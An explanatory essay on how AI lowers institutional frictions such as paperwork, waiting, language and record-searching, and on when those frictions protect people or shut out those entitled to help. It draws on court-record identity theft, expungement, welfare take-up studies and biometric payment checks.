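# Institutional frictions that AI lowers, and how to tell the protective ones from the harmful ones

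## How a cost can protect people without being designed to

An institutional friction is the time, money, effort, staff or information that someone needs to deal with an institution, or that an institution needs to act. A tenant who must take a morning off work to file a complaint faces one, and so does a police force that needs a whole team to follow one suspect. Legislators create some frictions on purpose, such as filing fees and waiting periods, but most exist because reading, writing, travelling, translating and persuading people take work. A friction is protective if the harm it prevents outweighs the good it blocks, and harmful if it mainly excludes people with a good claim or wastes effort while preventing little abuse. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of the reading, writing and translating, which reduces the work for honest applicants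 and fraudsters alike.

### Two costs around court records

In September 2003 Cynthia Lambert got a speeding ticket in Hamilton County, Ohio. The standard form listed her name, signature, home address, birth date, driver's license number and Social Security number, and the county's clerk of courts posted it on a searchable public website. About a year later two shops contacted her about purchases in her name. The buyer had shown a license with Lambert's details and a license number that was wrong by one digit, the same error that appeared on the posted ticket. According to the Sixth Circuit's 2008 appeal ruling in her suit against the county, *Lambert v. Hartman*, the clerk's office refused to take the ticket down because removing such records would take too much manpower. The thief admitted taking the details from the site and was sentenced to 139 months.

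The clerk who first put the county's records online, around 1998, reasoned that they were already public and electronic. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, quotes him in the Privacy + Security Blog's *Public Records and Identity Theft*. The clerk was right, but the website removed the need to travel to the courthouse and ask for records at the counter. Prosecutors accused a ring of eight people of stealing the details of hundreds, with losses of about $500,000, and the next clerk took down more than 320,000 documents. The indictment also listed other websites and stolen mail as sources, so thieves had other ways to get Social Security numbers. But the trip and the request had made it slow and conspicuous to look through strangers' traffic tickets in bulk.

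Michigan's process for clearing a criminal record mostly shut eligible people out. Under the rules in force until 2011, a person with a single conviction could, after five years without another, ask a court to expunge it, which removes it from public view. Prescott and Starr (2019), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, found that only 6.5% of eligible people got an expungement within five years of becoming eligible. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, applicants had to follow 11 separate instructions, get fingerprinted, make several visits to a police station and a courthouse, and spend about $100, not counting transport and lost wages. Many people did not know the law existed. About 75% of recent applications succeeded, so most people who missed out did so before reaching a judge.

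The hassle may have kept dangerous people from hiding their records, but Michigan already screened for dangerousness by requiring five clean years and letting a judge refuse. The paperwork mostly added a test of who knew the law and had free weekdays. Only 4.2% of recipients had a new conviction within five years, but that doesn't settle whether the paperwork protected anyone, since people who finish 11 steps are probably already careful, and Prescott and Starr attribute most of the low rate to such selection.

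AI is already reducing the work of reading court records elsewhere. *AI for Legal Aid* (Sonday, 2024) describes how a legal aid group in Tennessee used ChatGPT to read anonymized criminal records, separate convictions from mere charges and flag the charges that qualified for expungement. A second program drafted the petitions, and attorneys checked them. At a one-day clinic, the group expunged 324 charges for 98 people. By 2026, according to a speaker's biography for the Equal Justice University conference, the tool had helped clear thousands of non-convictions. The Ohio thieves needed the same ability to pick out useful fields from a pile of court records.

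### The cost-benefit model

Suppose someone expects a benefit *b* from an act that costs them *c*, and acts only when *b* > *c*. If a new tool cuts the cost from *c₀* to *c₁*, people with *b* > *c₀* act as before, at lower cost, and people with *b* ≤ *c₁* still don't act. The new acts are those with *c₁* < *b* ≤ *c₀*, a condition that good and bad acts can both meet.

An imaginary county keeps its files at a counter, where looking up a file costs $50 in travel and time. The county moves the files to a website, and the cost falls to $2. Later, an AI tool does each search for 5 cents.

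| Who wants to look | Looks wanted | Benefit per look | At $50 | At $2 | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers and reporters | 10 | $200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tenants checking a landlord | 400 | $20 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Identity thieves | 300 | $10 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| The idly curious | 5,000 | $1 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Total | | | 10 | 710 | 5,710 |

When the website opens, the tenants gain 400 × ($20 − $2) = $7,200, and the lawyers and reporters save 10 × $48 = $480, for a total of $7,680. If each theft costs its victim $500, the 300 thefts do $150,000 of damage, and the trip to the counter was a protective friction. With only 15 thefts, the damage would be $7,500, slightly less than the gains, and the same trip would count as a harmful friction. The trip costs $50 in both cases, so you can't tell from the $50 alone whether it is protective. That depends on how many harmful acts the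 lower cost allows and how much damage each one does.

Security researchers use the same reasoning to explain why attackers leave some people alone. According to *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), an attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to build than an attack on one with 10 million, but nowhere near 1,000 times less, so the smaller target may not be worth attacking. Tailoring an attack to each victim has also been expensive. A person used to have to search each machine for the one valuable document, so attackers settled for things worth stealing from anybody, such as card numbers. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimated the cost of writing scam emails, valuing the attacker's time at $100 an hour. With a 2023 language model, the work for all 112 recipients took 15 minutes, which comes to $25, or about 22 cents a person.

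### Lessig's four regulators and Surden's latent constraints

Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, counted costs like the courthouse trip as a form of regulation, alongside law. He introduced the approach in *The New Chicago School* (1998) and applied it to the internet in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He argues that four things regulate behavior: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Law threatens punishment, as a speed limit does. Social norms work through a community's disapproval, as when people frown on a racist joke. Markets regulate by price. Architecture is the physical world as people find it, including the parts that other people built. Lessig's examples include his inability to see through walls, which limits how much he can snoop, and a highway between two neighborhoods, which discourages people from mixing. Online, software serves as the architecture, as when a site requires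 a password. The regulation a person faces is the sum of all four.

*Regulation by Software* (2005) disputes extending the argument about walls to software, partly because software can fail suddenly. Harry Surden, another legal scholar, divides Lessig's architecture into two kinds of constraint in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007). A fence is an explicit structural constraint, because someone put it there to keep people out. A latent structural constraint is a cost that limits conduct only because of the state of technology, not because of any law or design.

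Surden's simplest example is a closed bag. People expect its contents to stay private because nobody across the room can see inside, and as long as that holds, no law against looking is needed. He then considers radio frequency identification (RFID), in which tiny chips on products respond to a radio reader from several feet away, through cloth or cardboard. If most goods carried unencrypted chips, a stranger with a reader could list what is in the bag, even though the law had not changed.

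Legislators respond to problems they can see, and a friction that suppresses some conduct also keeps it out of sight, so they write no rule against it. A new technology then lowers the friction, usually for good reasons such as convenience. Surden argues that this has the same effect on the people exposed as repealing a privacy law, except that nobody voted on a repeal or argued against one. A victim may then lose in court, as Lambert did. The Sixth Circuit had recognized a constitutional right to keep personal information private only where its release could lead to bodily harm or where the information was sexual, personal and humiliating, and it affirmed the dismissal of her claim. The difficulty of getting to the clerk's files had protected drivers before the website opened, but they had never had a legal right to that protection.

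The loss also tends to be abrupt, because a physical obstacle stops nearly everyone until a tool defeats it, and then it stops nobody. A law deters by degrees, since people can break it and would-be offenders weigh the penalty by the chance of getting caught. In the model, *c* is the effort plus the expected penalty, and a latent constraint consists entirely of effort. A penalty, though, can fall on thieves alone. In the county above, a 1% chance of a punishment worth $1,000 would add $10 to a thief's cost, enough to outweigh a $10 gain, and nothing to a tenant's. But the threat is real only if the police catch people, and the Ohio ring had allegedly reached hundreds of victims before the indictment.

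Surden would restrict only conduct known to be undesirable rather than restore all the old structural constraints, because those also block harmless and useful conduct. He ends with three questions to help policymakers identify undesirable conduct, and he would have them ask these early, while a technology is still spreading.

Government purchases of data are a recent example. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused a demand from the US Department of War to drop two limits on the use of its models, one of them on mass domestic surveillance. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can already legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can now combine those scattered records into a picture of any person's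 life, automatically and at scale. Amodei was defending his company's side of a contract dispute, but his argument has the same form as Surden's. The purchases were lawful all along, and the work of combining the records had limited what anyone could do with them.

### Five ways a friction protects

When each act takes time or money, one person can commit only so many. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic. An investigation by the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake (Fortune, 2021). A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million of them, or about 49 cents each. A 19-year-old student opposed to repeal filed 7.7 million with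 automated software, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Writing that many by hand, at one a minute, day and night, would have taken over 14 years, so ordinary software had removed this limit well before chatbots arrived.

Requiring effort also separates serious applicants from casual ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Levels of Friction*, compares friction to a price that rations something scarce where charging money would be awkward, as with job applications. Michigan's expungement rules sorted people this way to some extent. People with felonies applied more often than people with misdemeanors, and people were especially likely to get an expungement after losing a job or having their wages drop. But the sorting was very rough, because the rules also screened out most of the people who stood to gain.

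Delay gives facts time to come out. Michigan legislators chose a five-year wait, which let the state see who committed another crime before it sealed any records. Slowness can also restrain the state. Gao's *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier* treats slowness as one of the things that make democratic governments deliberate, but counts language barriers among the frictions that citizens are better off without.

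Anyone who needs fifty helpers to carry out a plan has to find fifty people who will not refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. According to a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Jones*, following one man for four weeks by traditional means would have taken a large team of agents.

Friction can also hide information. Before the clerk in Hamilton County put traffic tickets online, anyone could see them at the courthouse counter, but a thief had to know which one to ask for.

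### Five frictions and the AI abilities that lower them

| Friction | Where the cost comes from | AI ability that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Staff hours to watch, check and decide | Sorting and judging cases without a person on each one |
| Paperwork | Learning the rules, filling in forms, drafting | Reading rules and records, writing documents in the required form |
| Language | Hiring translators and interpreters, or going without | Translating text and speech |
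| Coordination | Finding partners, agreeing on terms, keeping track | Searching, messaging and following up on many people's behalf |
| Secrecy | Finding and connecting scattered records | Searching, matching and summarizing large collections |

A chatbot can do a good deal of this, but AI agents lower friction the most. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can use tools and carry out several steps on its own. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the model observes its surroundings, plans, calls a tool such as a web browser, updates its memory and checks the outcome. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) counts a system as an agent only if it does most of a task independently, though it may still depend on a person for critical decisions. In practice, it also needs write access to a computer and the ability to choose its tools. A chatbot that drafts an appeal letter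 doesn't meet these criteria. A system that finds the right form, fills it in, submits it and watches for the reply does, and it leaves the person little to do except decide to appeal.

The difference between a chatbot and an agent matters most for coordination. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists search, transaction, information, coordination and monitoring among the costs that agents can reduce in finance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a company that wants to leave its bank or payroll provider. The difficulty of moving data used to keep customers from leaving, whether or not the service was good, but agents can now handle the whole move. Most customers will be glad to lose that friction because it protected the provider.

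AI can also shift a burden from one party to another. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) gives the example of a lender whose AI processes applications faster while rejecting people for reasons nobody can inspect. The lender's administrative costs fall, but a rejected applicant has a harder time finding out why.

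## Whom forms and waiting keep out

Michigan's 11 steps to an expungement are an example of administrative burden, the difficulties people face in dealing with government. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) sorts these into three kinds of costs. Learning costs come from finding out that a program exists, whether you qualify and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees and appointments. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and a sense of lost control. In Michigan, finding out about the law was a learning cost, the fingerprinting was a compliance cost, and walking back into a police station was probably a psychological one.

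Donald Moynihan told the journalist Kalena Thomhave that red tape usually refers to the rules themselves, while burden refers to how people experience them. So the same form can be a light burden for a bookkeeper and a heavy one for someone who struggles to read. Moynihan and colleagues also argue that burden is often a deliberate political choice, including the choice of how much work the state leaves to the applicant. For example, a benefits office may ask for six months of payslips when it could look up the applicant's income itself. *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation* (Herd, Hoynes and colleagues, 2023) describes burdens as both a source and a consequence of inequality. Economists, however, have long argued that some burdens help the poor.

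### The case for an ordeal

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, consider a government that wants to help people who can't earn much, but it can observe only what they do earn. A capable person can work less and pass for a needy one, which makes them what the paper calls an impostor. Nichols and Zeckhauser define an ordeal as a burden that applicants must bear to qualify and that benefits nobody directly.

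Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another would gain 10. If applying reduces each person's well-being by 11 units, the first still applies, for a net gain of 89, and the second does not. The 11 units the first person loses are wasted, but the government avoids a payment that would have done little good and can spend the money on people like the first applicant.

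Their other numerical example uses a cap on earnings, which works the same way. A high earner makes 2 per hour and a low earner makes 1. Each person's well-being is ln(consumption) + ln(10 − hours worked), and the government taxes the high earner to pay the low earner.

| | Transfer | Low earner makes | Low earner's well-being | High earner's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 0 | 5.000 | 3.219 | 3.912 | 7.131 |
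| Transfer, no cap on earnings | 1.250 | 4.375 | 3.454 | 3.783 | 7.237 |
| Transfer, earnings capped | 1.575 | 3.600 | 3.500 | 3.748 | 7.248 |

Without a cap, the government can't transfer more than 1.25, because at any higher amount the high earner does better by cutting his hours and claiming. If it paid 1.575, the low earner would choose to make 4.213, and the high earner could match that income in about two hours of work and end up with 3.82 instead of 3.75. A cap of 3.6 makes claiming a worse choice for him. It hurts the low earner only a little, because it is close to the income she would choose, and it hurts an impostor more, because it is much further from the income he would choose. But the cap adds only 0.011 to total well-being, about a tenth of what the uncapped transfer adds, and Nichols and Zeckhauser think that two-person examples probably overstate the gains.

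Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument holds only if the requirement burdens impostors substantially more than the people the program is for. They suggest that menial work at low pay might meet this condition, since someone with an undeclared job would give up much more to do it than someone with few other options. They also discuss Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, which at the time would pay for the care of a little girl with viral encephalitis only if she stayed in the hospital. Most very sick people would rather be in a hospital, so the rule might separate people in need from impostors well on average. It worked badly in her case, and President Reagan had it waived. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that any workable restriction will let some impostors through and turn away some people in need.

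### When the needy person pays more

In the example with 100 and 10 units, suppose the burden of the form is equivalent to 5 units for a healthy, well-schooled applicant and 105 for someone who is ill or barely literate. Now the person who would gain 10 applies and the person who would gain 100 does not. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that Nichols and Zeckhauser's model gives this opposite result when applying takes mental effort rather than time, and is therefore harder for people with less earning power.

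Waiting can also keep out the wrong people. An hour in line costs a high earner more money, but each dollar matters more to a poor family. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013 draft) adds that better-off people may have easier ways around an obstacle. Someone who can afford the bus barely notices an extra kilometer, while someone on foot has to walk it. Stigma, poor information and trouble with self-control could also keep the poor away. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) describes a view from behavioral economics that poverty itself uses up attention, so poor people are more likely to miss out on things that would help them a great deal.

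All of this fits a small extension of the cost-benefit model. A person applies when *p* × *b* > *c*, where *p* is their perceived chance of success, *b* is the perceived benefit and *c* is the full burden of applying, including worry. An ordeal directs aid to the needy only if *pb*/*c* rises with need. We can't tell from theory whether it does, because poverty can raise *b*, raise *c* and distort *p* at once.

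### Staying home because you expect a no

In 2011, Indonesia's government tested requiring families to apply in person when it extended a cash program called PKH to new areas. PKH aimed at roughly the poorest 5% of households and paid an average of about $130 a year for six years. In 200 randomly chosen villages, the statistics office followed its usual procedure of listing households that were likely to be poor, visiting them and enrolling those that passed a test of about 30 questions on things like roofing and motorbikes. In another 200 villages, families had to come to a registration site to take the test, and officials later visited most of those who passed to check their answers. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) found that the families who got benefits were substantially poorer in the villages where they had to apply.

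The trip and the wait to apply cost an average of $1.70 per household. Alatas and colleagues report that 61% of households at the 5th percentile of consumption applied, against 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile. In the application villages, 16% of the poorest 5% received benefits, compared with 7% in villages where officials chose whom to visit. In the richer half, the shares were 1% and 2.5%. Beneficiaries in the application villages consumed 21% less per person than those in the other villages, but that estimate rests on only 159 beneficiary households and shrinks to 11% in a comparison within the same areas. A larger follow-up sample gave 18 to 19%. Even where households could apply, the program missed 84% of the poorest 5%.

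The researchers put some registration sites an average of 0.27 km from people's homes and others 1.83 km away. The nearer sites drew 15% more applicants. The mix of rich and poor showed no sign of changing, although the estimate is imprecise, so the trip itself may not have been what sorted rich from poor.

Alatas and colleagues conclude that well-off families stayed away mainly because they expected to be rejected, so even a small burden was enough to deter them. A household with median consumption had a 3.6% chance of passing the test, which made an application worth about $28 over six years, before any discount for the wait. Richer households had even lower odds. Applicants also faced the $1.70 cost of applying and had to overcome a general reluctance to apply, which Alatas and colleagues estimate was equivalent to about $8 on average.

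They had good reason to expect it. Before registration, facilitators from a local nonprofit held meetings in each hamlet, explained that the program was for the very poor and gave examples of the questions. The application villages therefore had a higher compliance cost but a lower learning cost. The facilitators did not reveal the exact scoring, which probably helped. In the model, about half of all households judge their chances by how poor they are overall rather than by the assets that the government counts. A family with a good income and a shabby roof might stay home if it knew only that the program was for the poor, but it would apply if it knew the formula.

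### Letters, phone help and closed offices

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo tested the effect of making it easier to apply for SNAP, the US food aid program. In 2012, SNAP reached 42% of eligible older people, compared with 83% of everyone eligible. They randomly divided 31,888 Pennsylvanians aged 60 and over who had Medicaid but not SNAP into three equal groups. The first got no contact. The second got a letter saying they probably qualified and giving a state phone number to call. The third got nearly the same letter, but with the number of a nonprofit, Benefits Data Trust, whose staff filled in the application over the phone, helped collect documents and dealt with follow-up questions.

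Within nine months, 6% of people who got no letter had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only a letter and 18% of those who got a letter and help. About 30% of people in each letter group called the number they were given, so the difference between those groups arose after the call. Among callers, 45% enrolled if they got help and 23% if they didn't. Forgetting also mattered. When the researchers left out a reminder postcard that cost about 35 cents, enrollment after the letter alone was 9% instead of 11%. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo estimate that each additional enrollee cost about $20 with letters alone and $60 with letters and help.

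The people who came in this way were less needy than those who enrolled on their own. SNAP pays less to people with higher incomes, and the average monthly benefit was $146 for enrollees who got no letter and $101 for those who got a letter and help. About a third of the assisted enrollees would have enrolled anyway, so the people brought in by the help averaged only about $80. They also had fewer chronic illnesses and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. Nichols and Zeckhauser would have expected this, because the people put off by the hassle had less to gain.

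However, the 70% who never called were needier than the callers on all of these measures. Phone help made applying easier only for people who opened the letter and called. The data also suggest that needier people underestimate the benefit more. In the model, their *b* is too low, and an easier form does little to raise it.

The US Social Security Administration closed 118 field offices after 2000. Staff in these offices help people apply for disability benefits but don't make the medical decision. Deshpande and Li compared zip codes that had just lost their nearest office with zip codes that would lose theirs more than two years later. Applications fell by 10% and awards by 16%, and neither had recovered after two years. Each zip code lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 awards a quarter, so about four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with roughly 55% of all applications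 in the comparison areas.

Applications fell by 14% among high school dropouts, 7% among high school graduates and 5% among college graduates. They fell by only 3% among people whose condition examiners did not expect to improve, and by 5% among people the agency would have refused. The largest drop, 34%, was among people who would have been refused at first but won on appeal.

Driving to another office took about 10 minutes longer, but Deshpande and Li attribute only 4% of the lost applications to distance. They attribute 54% to crowding at the remaining offices and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. The average wait at the remaining offices rose by less than five minutes and processing time by 3.4 days, yet the drop in applications implies that people on the verge of applying valued their time at $100 an hour. Applicants had earned about $15,000 a year on average before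 they applied, so the $100 figure probably reflects confusion and discouragement more than the value of their time.

### Why the studies disagree

Deshpande and Li contrast their result with those from Indonesia and Pennsylvania, where hassle mostly kept out people with less need. One reason for the difference is the kind of work involved. In Indonesia, applicants only had to show up and wait, and an official asked the questions and wrote down the answers. A US disability claim requires detailed accounts of medications, treatment, tests, work history and daily activities. A poor farmer can stand in line as well as a rich one, but a mental illness may make it much harder to assemble a medical history. After the closings, awards for mental conditions fell by 19%, compared with 13% for physical ones.

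People also differed in how well they could judge their chances. Well-off Indonesians could tell that they would probably fail. Americans with the most severe disabilities could be fairly sure of success, and few of them gave up. Applicants whom the government would have found eligible only on appeal could not be sure, and they dropped out in the greatest numbers. A small hurdle screens people well when they know their chances, but otherwise it deters those who are unsure, including many with a good claim.

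The studies also use different standards of need. The better-off half of Indonesian households did not qualify under PKH's rules, so keeping them out was protective. In Pennsylvania, the less needy people were still poor enough for Medicaid, and the state approved about three-quarters of applications whether or not applicants had help. The hassle there looks harmful because it kept out people who were entitled to food aid, even if to a smaller amount. Whether the disability closings were harmful depends on whom you think the program is for. By the government's own standard of disability, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings cost society 5.4 times what they saved, for a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only the most severely disabled count as deserving, the closings produce a net gain.

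### When an AI agent does the paperwork

Webb works at AI Studio, a UK government team that explores how AI agents could help people use public services. His *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas* uses the three costs to prompt new designs. He cites an estimate that people in the UK spend 15 billion hours a year on personal administration of every kind, not only dealings with government. He imagines agents that take over the learning, compliance and even psychological costs, and so make access more equal. Webb describes this as a long-term picture, and it is a design goal rather than a measured result.

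The helpers in Pennsylvania did much of what such an agent would do: they asked questions, filled in the form, submitted it and followed up. Letters with help cost about $7 for each person contacted, against $1 for letters alone, and most of the expense was the helpers' labor. If an agent could do the work equally well without raising the cost above that of the letter alone, the cost per additional enrollee would fall from about $60 to less than $9. Equal quality is a big assumption, because a trained person on the phone can notice that a caller is confused or has the wrong document. The Tennessee expungement clinic suggests that software can handle the reading and drafting, but the clinic still relied on attorneys, and people had to get there.

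An agent could replace some of what people lost when Social Security offices became crowded, because it has no waiting room. It is less clear whether the right people would use it. After an office closed, online applications rose by about 14%, from a low base, and mostly among high school graduates. Applications in person or by phone fell by 19%, partly because only one of the two disability programs accepted online claims at the time. Applications to that program fell by about half as much as applications to the other. If people have to seek out an agent themselves, the better educated are likely to benefit first. An agent that talks with people in their own language might do better than a website did, since it takes less reading.

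An agent that waits for instructions can't help someone who has never heard of SNAP or doesn't believe they qualify. Pennsylvania's letters reached such people only because the state used its Medicaid list to find them, and most still didn't respond. An agent with access to that kind of list could call, write again or prepare the application in advance, but a private chatbot would usually have to wait for the person to ask.

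For programs like Indonesia's, easy applications could weaken the sorting. If every household had an agent that applied on its behalf, *c* would be close to zero, and even a 3.6% chance would be worth taking. Alatas and colleagues simulated a similar case in which everyone takes the asset test. The poorest did about as well as when they had to apply, or slightly better, but more households that weren't poor got benefits, because more of them took the test and it makes mistakes. Families with more than twice the consumption the program aimed at still had up to a 5 to 10% chance of passing. An agent that knew the scoring formula would make this worse by telling better-off families that they look poor on paper. The government would have to rely more on its own checks, which are increasingly automated, and process many more claims.

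Governments can also drop the application. A New York Review of Books review of Herd and Moynihan's 2018 book on administrative burden gives automatic benefits as an example of removing a burden altogether. Automatic enrollment would reach Pennsylvanians who never open their mail, as long as the state has accurate records on them. In Indonesia, the usual procedure started from old survey lists, which village leaders and officials could add to, and it enrolled only 7% of the poorest households. Families the lists had missed did better where they could apply.

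## What happened when governments computerized their checks

An office that pays out money must check whether each claim is genuine. A caseworker reads payslips, a clerk compares a face with a card, or a loan officer reviews a firm's accounts. Between 2007 and 2021, governments in the United States and India replaced several such checks with call centers, fingerprint readers and online forms, and economists and auditors measured the results. Any check can lead to a wrong payment, which goes to someone with no right to the money, or a wrong refusal, which denies money to someone entitled to it.

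### Indiana replaces caseworkers with call centers

Before 2007, an Indiana family applying for food aid (SNAP) had its own caseworker at the county welfare office, who met the family in person and helped with the forms. The office also handled Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children. Governor Mitch Daniels thought the arrangement was wasteful and open to fraud. In one case, a caseworker had colluded with members of an Indianapolis church to take $62,000 in food stamps and cash aid. In December 2006 the state awarded the computer company IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract, and about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centers.

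People now applied online or by phone. Staff picked tasks from a computerized queue, so a caller got a different operator each time and no one followed a case from start to finish. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how this made the check harder to pass. IBM wanted every record in electronic form, so clients had to resubmit documents that the state held only on paper. Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, which was grounds for denial, and the denial notice didn't say what the mistake was. By early 2009 the system had lost nearly 283,000 documents. Call center workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended a denial just to make their processing times look better.

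Some of the worst stories come from the state's later lawsuit against IBM, so the state had a reason to tell them. In one, a woman with terminal cancer missed her renewal interview because she was in the hospital, and she lost her benefits even though she called to explain. In another, a deaf client had to do her interview by telephone.

The enrollment figures don't depend on the lawsuit. Indiana converted its counties in three waves, starting with small rural ones in October 2007, and stopped in January 2009 after reaching 59 of 92. Wu and Meyer compared those 59 with 31 of the others, leaving out the two most populous. SNAP enrollment in the two groups had moved together for 18 years, then diverged as soon as IBM took over. The recession is an unlikely explanation because unemployment followed similar paths in both groups. Enrollment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM didn't handle,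 barely differed between them.

One year after conversion, the IBM counties had 15% fewer people on SNAP, 24% fewer on TANF and 4% fewer on Medicaid than they would otherwise have had. In a typical month after the change, an extra 0.74% of SNAP recipients dropped out. Over a year, that would shrink the rolls by 8 or 9%, before counting people who came back.

TANF families had to prove their eligibility again every six months, and Medicaid recipients usually every twelve. TANF families are also needier and may cope less well with paperwork, so Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been on TANF, SNAP and Medicaid before the change. Over the next three years TANF enrollment in this group fell by 11.5%, SNAP by 4.2% and Medicaid by almost nothing. Because these were the same people dealing with the same call centers, the frequency and difficulty of renewal probably explain most of the gap.

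The Indiana data also help to explain why economists disagree about whether hassle keeps out the people who need benefits least. New SNAP recipients in the IBM counties had incomes 8.9% lower than the comparison would predict, so the burden had deterred better-off applicants. But the people leaving SNAP were also poorer, by 7.9%, and 5.1% more likely to have a disability in the household. Wu and Meyer argue that hassle discourages both the least needy and the most needy, but that people with little to gain are common among first-time applicants and rare among those renewing for the third time. This fits both Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's result for new applicants in Pennsylvania and the opposite result that Homonoff and Somerville reported in 2021 for people renewing SNAP.

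Judged only by the average recipient, the system seemed to be working, because the people who remained on SNAP were slightly poorer than before and slightly more likely to be disabled. Overpayments in Indiana also fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, which suggests that some of the people who left the program were ineligible, although that figure covers the whole state, including the counties IBM never reached. There was also less to fix than the governor suggested. In 2007, Indiana's SNAP error rates were only slightly above the national average and below those of Ohio and Michigan.

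Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and moved decisions back to local offices, where people could again talk to a caseworker. Four years later, SNAP enrollment in the IBM counties was still about 3% lower, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Medicaid enrollment was 2% lower, so about half of the original drop remained.

### Fingerprints in Andhra Pradesh

India's rural employment program, known as NREGS, promises every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. In the state of Andhra Pradesh, village officials called Field Assistants recorded who had worked and sent the lists to a subdistrict office. Wages went into post office accounts, and workers could withdraw them by showing a job card and a passbook. Many workers, especially those who couldn't read, gave their passbooks to the Field Assistant, who withdrew the cash in bulk and distributed it in the village.

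Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, give an example of how an official could steal wage money. A worker has earned 100 rupees. The official reports 150, pays the worker 90 and keeps 60. Ten of those rupees come from the worker, who may notice, and fifty from the government, which is far away and less likely to. Officials could also claim wages for people who did not exist, or for real people who had done no work and did not know they were listed.

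The state's new system used Smartcards, which carried a photograph and usually a chip that stored the holder's fingerprints. To pay someone, an agent put the card in a handheld device, which scanned a randomly chosen finger and compared it with the print on the card. The agent then handed over the cash and a printed receipt. Some devices also announced the amount in Telugu, the local language, for people who couldn't read the receipt. The agents were local women, and the state barred relatives of village officials from the job.

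Muralidharan and colleagues drew lots to decide which subdistricts would get the system first. Their comparison covered 157 subdistricts, home to about 19 million people, and the late group waited more than two years. Leakage, the share of government payments that households did not report receiving when surveyed, fell 12.7 percentage points, from about 31% to about 18%. Household earnings from the program rose 24% while government spending on it stayed the same. Workers got their pay six to ten days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment.

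The share of households that got work rose by 7.1 percentage points, from 42%, even though corrupt officials lost money and might have stopped organizing work. Officials could no longer easily collect wages in the names of people who had done nothing, and their best response seems to have been to arrange real work to match the hours they reported. The researchers found no sign that poor or vulnerable groups did worse. They estimated that leakage in the employment program fell by $38.5 million a year, against a cost of about $4 million.

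Leakage fell by 41% even though only about half of payments used Smartcards after two years. The state moved a village to the new system once 40% of recipients had enrolled. From then on the local agent paid everybody, and people without a card could still collect their money with the old documents and a paper list. That exemption left room for fraud. If honest workers enrolled and the only names left without cards were invented, leakage would hardly fall until the state stopped paying people without cards. In practice it fell with the exemption in place, and people whose enrollment had gone wrong still got paid.

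Fingerprint checks explain only part of the improvement. In villages that switched, people without cards also got their money faster, because the cash no longer came through a distant post office. Leakage fell only among people who had cards. The comparison by card status was not randomized, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but it fits how the system worked. The banks also had a reason to get money to people, because they earned a 2% commission on payments delivered in converted villages, whereas Indiana's call center staff could improve their numbers by turning people down.

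Other governments may not be able to copy the result. According to VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments*, Andhra Pradesh had more administrative capacity than many other Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the project. The trial also took place in eight districts where an earlier attempt had stalled, and the state gave those districts to banks that had already solved the main problems elsewhere.

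### Fingerprints in Jharkhand

Jharkhand, a poorer state in eastern India, used to let households collect subsidized grain from ration shops by showing a ration card. It then began requiring a fingerprint, which a machine in the shop had to match to Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, found that corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million people entitled to the grain lost access to it at some point during the reforms.

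The state introduced the reforms in two steps. It began by requiring only the fingerprint, and it randomized where the machines arrived first. This did not reduce leakage. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and people who had not registered an ID beforehand received 10% less. The state then began using the machines' records to decide how much grain each shop should get. Leakage fell, and so did the amount that reached households.

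The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors complained in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, that public summaries of the study gave the impression that an experiment had shown biometric checks cut leakage. They are right that the experiment did not show this. Leakage fell with the second step, where the researchers had to rely on a before-and-after comparison, so the cause is less certain. The evidence of harm to people without a registered ID is stronger because it comes from the randomized step.

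A similar machine worked much better in Andhra Pradesh, partly because the theft was of a different kind. Field Assistants mostly stole by claiming wages for people who weren't there, and a fingerprint reader makes that difficult. In a ration shop the customer is usually standing at the counter, and the machine doesn't check how much grain they get. The dealer can take a valid fingerprint, record five kilos and hand over four.

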